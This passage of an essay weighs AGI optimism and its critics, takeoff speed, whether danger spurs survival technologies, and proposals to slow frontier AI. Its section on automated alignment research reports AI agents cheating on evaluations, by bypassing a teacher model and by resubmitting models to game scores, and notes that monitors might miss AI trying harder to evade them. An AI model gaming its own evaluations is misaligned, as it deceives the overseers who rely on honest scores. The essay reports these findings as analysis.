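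Lanier most feared that the very rich would become nearly immortal and turn into something like a separate species. He thought biological engineering would stay expensive because programmers would never get much better at writing complex, reliable software. This part of his argument is much weaker now that AI writes much of the code at the companies that build it. By his own reasoning, better software would make long life cheaper and so reduce the danger of an immortal elite. But he also expected that whatever made immortality cheap would make biological weapons cheap.

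The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader attack on seven overlapping movements, which they call by the acronym TESCREAL and believe are behind the race to build AGI. These include singularitarianism, transhumanism (which favours using technology to enhance people) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to people who might live in the distant future). They argue that much of the drive towards AGI is rooted in British and American eugenics and that the old prejudices persist, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the project page of Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the builders avoid accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity".

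Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share unspoken assumptions, such as that the future will get very strange very soon. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the TESCREAL beliefs as if they accepted them all. Yet Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen says that people who delay it have blood on their hands. Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists mostly disagree about facts, because anyone who thinks AI could kill everybody within thirty years will worry about it, whether or not they care about the distant future.

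Brennan is right that the TESCREAL label groups together people who want opposite things. The argument from eugenics is also the weakest part of Gebru and Torres's case, because the history of a movement cannot show whether the systems it builds harm people today. Their claim about power does not depend on that history, since a few companies own the most capable systems and decide who may use them, regardless of which ideas influenced their founders.

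Amodei's own account of work supports the political criticism, because his description of the abundance, the most detailed one, does not explain how most people would get a share of it. He expects people to keep their jobs at first, because if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable. Eventually, however, AI would be so good and so cheap that most people might have nothing to sell, and the present economic system would no longer make sense. He mentions a universal basic income as part of an answer, as well as an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people, but says that nobody has yet imagined well what should replace the present system.

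Defenders of technology can reply that progress has helped people who owned none of it. Brennan notes that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, whereas 96% do now. Amodei adds that mobile phones began as a luxury and are now cheap enough for most people. These are good reasons to expect new medicines to spread. They are less reassuring about power, because institutions still depended on ordinary people during that earlier progress, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could end that dependence.

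Calling the outcome inevitable makes the question of ownership easier to ignore. Lanier called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the idea of inevitability back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from how fast coal extraction was doubling. It credits Vinge with the first published claim, in 1983, that a technological singularity was bound to come. Ten years later, Vinge expected the human desire for competitive advantage to be one of the forces that would bring it about. A race between competitors is hard to leave, but the people in it still make the decisions and could agree on different rules.

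Amodei thinks market forces make AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable. He also says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched wealthy countries and did little for poor ones, and that avoiding this will take a great deal of deliberate work. If he is right, markets are much more likely to produce the inventions than to distribute them fairly.

### What intelligence cannot fix alone

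Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but smallpox survived until the 1970s. For most of that time, people lacked the money, organisation and cooperation to get the vaccine to everyone who needed it. More intelligent researchers would have helped with only some of these problems.

Amodei takes the objection seriously and suggests that we ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a task benefits from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same. Apart from the laws of physics, he lists four things that intelligence may have to wait for or work around:

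- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Physicists have plenty of theories about fundamental particles but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Chaotic systems, such as the weather, stay hard to predict even with vastly more computing power.
- **People.** Laws, habits and public fears can restrict a technology that works, as has happened with nuclear power.

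He is still optimistic about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than once, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as often. He does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because 100 years of progress in one year would require too many experiments and pieces of equipment to work the first time.

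The forecast is plausible in outline, but some of the details go beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, so the 95% reduction he considers possible would take almost 150 years of ordinary progress. In the dream scenario, sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Growth of 20% a year would raise income from $2,000 per person to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is roughly $13,000, so reaching it would take slightly more than ten years, or longer if the population grows.

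Getting treatments to people is slower than inventing them. Amodei hopes that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, though he notes that some people may refuse treatments they do not trust. He is less confident about economic growth, which corruption and weak institutions can hold back.

He makes no such promise about peace. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict and is likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. Unlike researchers fighting a disease, an army that gets better advice from AI may face an opponent that does too. Many conflicts also have little to do with ignorance. Two countries that claim the same island may understand each other perfectly and still both want it. An AI system might propose a compromise, but it could not make either government prefer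 that to having the island.

Intelligence is therefore most likely to help where people agree on the goal but don't know how to reach it, as with most diseases. It is much less likely to help where people disagree about the goal or those in charge benefit from the problem.

### How takeoff speed affects the promise

Predictions of utopia do not require a hard takeoff. Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks physical and social limits would make the effect on the rest of science smaller than people imagine. He writes that the pace he predicts is probably close to the limit of what society could absorb "without extreme turbulence".

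In a hard takeoff, whoever controlled the AI would probably gain power before most of the benefits arrived. Software might improve enormously within months, but Amodei estimates that even an excellent new drug would take about a year to develop and test, and researchers may need several attempts. One company or government could gain a decisive advantage before the first new cure reached a patient. Those who owned the systems when the takeoff began would then mainly determine who benefited, since legislatures often need years to change a tax or agree on a treaty.

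The same difficulty affects Amodei's plan for international politics. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, and then to share the benefits with countries that support it. If the lead grew slowly, other countries could bargain over their share while the coalition still needed them. In a hard takeoff, they might have nothing left to bargain with and would have to rely on the coalition's goodwill.

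A soft takeoff leaves time for elections, court cases and the correction of bad laws. It also gives the winners time to buy rivals, fund politicians and make public services depend on their systems. In the earlier example, in which the owners' wealth grows by 20% a year and everyone else's by 3%, suppose a government introduces a tax that makes both grow at the same rate. The ratio of the owners' wealth to everyone else's would stop at about twice its original value if the tax came after five years, but at almost ten times if it came after fifteen, when the owners would also have far more money to spend opposing it.

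## Whether danger would bring survival technologies in time

Some people who expect AI to become dangerous think the danger would drive people to invent survival technologies. These are technologies valued mainly for keeping people alive through a danger, such as vaccines, shelters and methods of keeping AI safe. When a threat becomes plain, governments spend money they had refused to spend, talented people leave other work to address it, and voters accept measures they would have rejected a year earlier.

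There is good evidence that people shift effort towards countering threats they recognise. It is much less certain that they would recognise this one early enough, or that their effort would succeed before the harm was done.

### Scarcity as a spur to invention

The British economist John Hicks gave the idea its standard form in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). When one input becomes expensive relative to others, businesses look for inventions that use less of it, so high wages encourage labour-saving machines. Economists call this induced innovation. David Popp tested the theory on American patents from 1970 to 1994 in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002). A 10% rise in energy prices eventually led to about 3.5% more patenting of energy technologies, and more than half of that increase came within five years. Inventors also patented more where earlier research had given them more to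 build on.

The Danish economist Ester Boserup applied similar reasoning to hunger in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965). Thomas Malthus had argued that the food supply limits population. Boserup answered that a growing population pushes farmers to get more food from the same land by ploughing, manuring, irrigating and leaving it fallow for shorter periods. Farmers often knew of these methods already but avoided them because they took more work. Her theory is therefore largely about people adopting known methods, which took generations. If a good safety method exists and AI companies avoid it because of the cost, fear could bring it into use quickly. Her cases offer little evidence that fear would lead people to invent a method that doesn't exist yet.

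Somebody also has to be willing to pay for a survival technology, however badly it is needed. A factory owner who installs a labour-saving machine keeps the savings, but protection against a catastrophe benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing. Drug-resistant bacteria kill more than a million people a year, yet several large drug companies have given up antibiotic research. Doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant to it, so the company sells very little.

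### Vinge's settlements off Earth

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) asked how people might survive without superhuman machines. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. In his alternative, programmers never learn to exploit better hardware. Large automation projects fail spectacularly, demand for faster chips disappears, and people come to call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

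Humanity would then face its older dangers without help from AI. Vinge sketched three futures: a return to nuclear standoff, a long golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the wheel much more plausible than the golden age. He worried most that people have only one civilisation to learn from, so nobody knows how dangerous a nuclear standoff really is or whether a full recovery from collapse is possible. He called self-sufficient settlements away from Earth the best hope for humanity's long-term survival. They would keep one disaster from killing everyone, and their separate histories would let people compare civilisations.

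The main obstacle was the price of reaching orbit, which by his figures had stayed at $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram since about 1980. He wanted people to reject any large human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut the price at least tenfold. He thought prizes or guaranteed orders might achieve that, but an arms race was perhaps most likely to bring the cut about. He deplored that prospect and conceded that cheap access to space comes very close to being a weapon of mass destruction.

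This history fits poorly with the claim that danger brings protection. Nuclear war was an obvious threat throughout the period when launch prices did not fall. Prices fell after 2010, largely for commercial reasons. A 2008 NASA contract helped by promising SpaceX $1.6 billion for cargo flights, much like the guaranteed orders Vinge had suggested. By the early 2020s the company's list price was roughly $3,000 a kilogram, still short of his tenfold cut.

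Vinge added that he was not proposing settlements as a way to escape the singularity. They would be poor protection against a hostile superhuman AI, which could probably reach anywhere people could.

### Fear of rivals

Vinge's 1993 essay argues separately that competition would compel nations to build superhuman AI whatever the danger. In a passage Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the threat, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law against it, he argued, would only ensure that somebody else got it first. The 2007 talk, by contrast, presents danger as a reason to build protection.

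In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The claim is too strong as a law of history, though. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for its rivals. The Soviet Union then signed the 1972 treaty banning them and secretly built an enormous programme. Vinge would have predicted that kind of cheating, but the Americans did not resume their own programme, and the Soviet Union gained no lasting advantage. AI would be harder to give up because it earns so much money.

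American AI developers might keep their lead if they slowed down modestly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They learn from American models, published methods and stolen secrets, so they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American companies' compute, or on their use of AI to do AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These are rough estimates for a policy nobody has tried, and are of little use for judging a complete halt.

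### Three crash programmes

The cases people usually cite for necessity as a spur are the atomic bomb, penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines.

| Programme | Alarm | Working product | Time taken | Earlier research it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, August 1939 | First test, July 1945 | 5 years 11 months | Discovery of the neutron (1932) and of nuclear fission (1938) |
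| Mass-produced penicillin | Outbreak of war, September 1939 | Enough for the Normandy landings, June 1944 | 4 years 9 months | Fleming's discovery (1928) |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Publication of the virus's genome, January 2020 | First authorisation in Britain, December 2020 | 11 months | Decades of work on messenger RNA, and years on related viruses |

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942 and had a working weapon in about three years, at a cost of about $2 billion. If the alarm had come in 1929, no amount of money would have bought a bomb, because nobody had yet discovered the neutron. The scientists had feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one and surrendered two months before the test. The weapon built in response became a danger itself.

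Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Infections were killing huge numbers of people at the time, yet few researchers pursued the discovery for the next ten years. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up at Oxford shortly before the war, mainly out of scientific interest. Their first patient, a policeman, began to recover in February 1941 but died after the supply of penicillin ran out. Florey took the work to the United States that summer, where government scientists and drug companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks and found a more productive strain. Wartime demand turned penicillin into a mass product in about three years, but the drug had been discovered before the war.

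Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome and injected its first volunteer nine weeks later. It could move this quickly because Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA so that the body tolerates it, and because earlier outbreaks of related viruses had taught researchers which protein to target. Even so, countries had recorded about 1.8 million deaths by the end of 2020. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

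Alarm drew money and talent to all three programmes. But in each case somebody had already made the crucial discovery, so the programmes are much stronger evidence that urgency speeds up development than that it speeds up discovery.

### The programmes nobody celebrates

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. AIDS has since killed more than 40 million people, and funders have spent billions of dollars, but there is still no licensed vaccine. The virus mutates quickly and lies dormant in the body's cells, and almost nobody recovers from it naturally, so researchers had no successful immune response to imitate. Demand did bring drug combinations that kept infected people alive, but not until 1996, twelve years after the announcement.

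Anyone who judges crash programmes by the famous ones will overlook cases like this. Suppose twenty dangers each prompt an urgent effort and five of the efforts succeed in time. If only those five become famous, urgent efforts will seem to succeed every time, although only a quarter did. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that came through a selection. It is worst for the dangers that matter most here, those that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record that the remedy came too late.

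### Lead times and takeoffs

Even the successful programmes seem slow compared with a hard takeoff. The next table shows how much of the time each programme took would have been available if the warning had come on the first day of a takeoff and the remedy had to be ready by the last day.

| Length of takeoff | Atomic bomb | Penicillin | COVID-19 vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2% of the way | 2% of the way | 13% of the way |
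| One year | 17% of the way | 21% of the way | Ready, with five weeks to spare |
| Ten years | Ready, with four years to spare | Ready, with five years to spare | Ready, with nine years to spare |

If takeoff lasted only weeks, people would have only the protection they had already built. A year would be enough for the fastest programme in the table, but not for delivering its product to most of the world. Ten years would be enough for all three programmes, but not for an HIV vaccine.

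Governments could take alarm before the takeoff. If they acted on the warnings of 2026 as they acted on the coronavirus genome, they would have nine years of work done before a hard takeoff in 2035. But people tend to develop survival technologies in response to threats that are already plain, and an abrupt takeoff might not be plain until it was under way. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if recursive self-improvement makes each new model a bigger jump from the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

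AI could also speed up the remedies, but how much this would help depends on the kind of remedy. Moderna spent only a few days of its eleven-month vaccine programme on design, and trials and manufacturing took nearly all the rest. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about 1% of the time. A method of keeping AI safe might consist entirely of software and need no factory, so it has the best chance of any survival technology of keeping up with the danger.

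### Protection first

Since the 2000s Bostrom has argued for what he calls differential technological development, which means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, so that the protection arrives first. The idea is useful even if superhuman AI is bound to come, as Vinge believes, because people could still influence which other technologies exist by then.

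In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking. He called this "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for defensive and the rest for acceleration. His examples include air filters that remove viruses from buildings, faster vaccines, and software whose security a computer can prove. Many of these would work against a whole class of threats, so nobody would have to predict the next virus. They are less convincing as protection against a superhuman AI, which might attack in ways no one had anticipated. Buterin seems to accept this, since in a 2025 follow-up he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

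### Using AI to make AI safe

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. If AI speeds up research on making AI more capable, it might also speed up alignment research. Anthropic published two tests of this in 2026.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on how people might supervise a machine more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the people and taught a larger one. The score was the fraction of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full potential that the student closed. For example, if the teacher performs at 50 and the student could reach 80, a student that reaches 65 after the teaching gets a score of 0.5. Two human researchers spent seven days improving known methods and got 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and got 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

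The best method also worked on mathematics, where it scored 0.94, and less well on programming, where it scored 0.47. But when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some of the AIs doing the research also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher model and had the student model pick that answer.

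Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's rules. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on small models for about half an hour each, and shared the results. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

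The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, usually within a working day. The comparison was unfair to the humans, who had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it, whereas each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is better evidence that AI can try many ideas with little effort than that its ideas are better.

In the trial closest to what a takeoff would require, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was only two points behind on the ECI. In a fast takeoff, the system being aligned might be much further ahead of the one aligning it.

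Chen and colleagues limit their claim to faults that people already know how to measure. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. They warn that an AI trying harder to evade detection could do worse. They also think alignment may improve more slowly than capability. An agent can run dozens of half-hour experiments in two days but can't finish even one on a fault that appears only after three days of work.

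Faults that nobody has thought to measure are a more serious gap. When Anthropic investigated security incidents involving its models, it found that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour. A slow takeoff permits this kind of trial and error, and automated researchers could make each correction faster, but only after somebody has noticed the fault.

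### A window that may close

The most prominent warning against waiting for the crisis is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026 by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. They do not claim that an explosion is certain, and they judge that the gains from automation are still below the threshold needed for one. But once an explosion begins, they write, "the window for action may close".

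One set of historical estimates of the returns to research gives a rough idea of how long the window might be. If returns stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. Eighteen months is longer than the COVID-19 vaccine took, but much shorter than the other two programmes took.

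The paper's case for preparing early depends mostly on an imbalance between threats and remedies. AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, by contrast, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI. The paper also warns that if people take less part in AI research, they could lose the expertise to spot its faults, and that a state or company with a sudden lead could escape the checks on its power. Laws and institutions that guard against this take years to build.

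Chan and colleagues ask governments to do three things:

- **Find out what is happening.** Companies would report how far AI has automated their research, how fast it is progressing and how they divide their spending. Outside inspectors might work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.
- **Prepare to steer and restrain it.** Options include making further development conditional on safety measures, limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and finding ways to pause particular work in data centres. Countries would also develop methods of verifying agreements with one another.
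- **Prepare society to adapt.** Governments would write emergency plans, pay for medical defences and build safeguards against their own misuse of AI.

Because danger creates demand for survival technologies too late, some of these proposals try to create it earlier. The paper suggests prizes, tax incentives and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product before anyone has invented it. Reporting is the easiest measure to defend, since it would be valuable even without an intelligence explosion. Restraints are riskier, and the authors acknowledge that a government could abuse badly designed ones to hold back every company except its favourite. They also list reasons why the danger might be smaller than they fear, including that AI may surpass people in narrow fields long before it does so in general.

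### Buying time

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed, within a country or worldwide, and suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

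Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than arranging one. White found policymakers around the world struggling to agree (*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow*). Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break competition law. This risk is serious enough that Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) wrote a guide to limiting it (*10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*).

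Amodei (2026) went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its alignment and better protect it from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wants laws to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first.

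A six-week pause in pretraining is a real concession among companies rarely more than a few months apart, and it counts a little against Vinge's claim that competition rules out restraint. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, the shift of talent that the argument from necessity predicts. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that even its standards are woefully inadequate.

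Smith objects that halving the pace of progress would delay an explosion by only two to five years. He allows that pacing might work if AI improved steadily. In an explosion, though, he expects any sudden leap in understanding alignment to come from the superintelligent AI itself, which would then decide its own aims.

Smith's arithmetic is reasonable, but two to five years is not small by the standard of past emergencies. Two years is more than twice as long as the COVID-19 vaccine took, and five is longer than the wartime effort to mass-produce penicillin. The timing of the slowdown also matters more than Smith allows. Halving the pace during a six-week takeoff would gain only six weeks, but halving it for the years beforehand could gain enough time for a crash programme. Smith is right that the extra time would help little if alignment turned out to be like the search for an HIV vaccine,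 with nobody knowing what a solution would look like.

A slowdown could also delay safety research, because automated alignment researchers run on the most capable models available. Delaying the next model while safety researchers keep full use of the current one avoids most of this problem. The agents that Chen and colleagues used worked in runs of up to 48 hours, so a six-week delay allows about twenty consecutive runs on every fault that people know how to measure.
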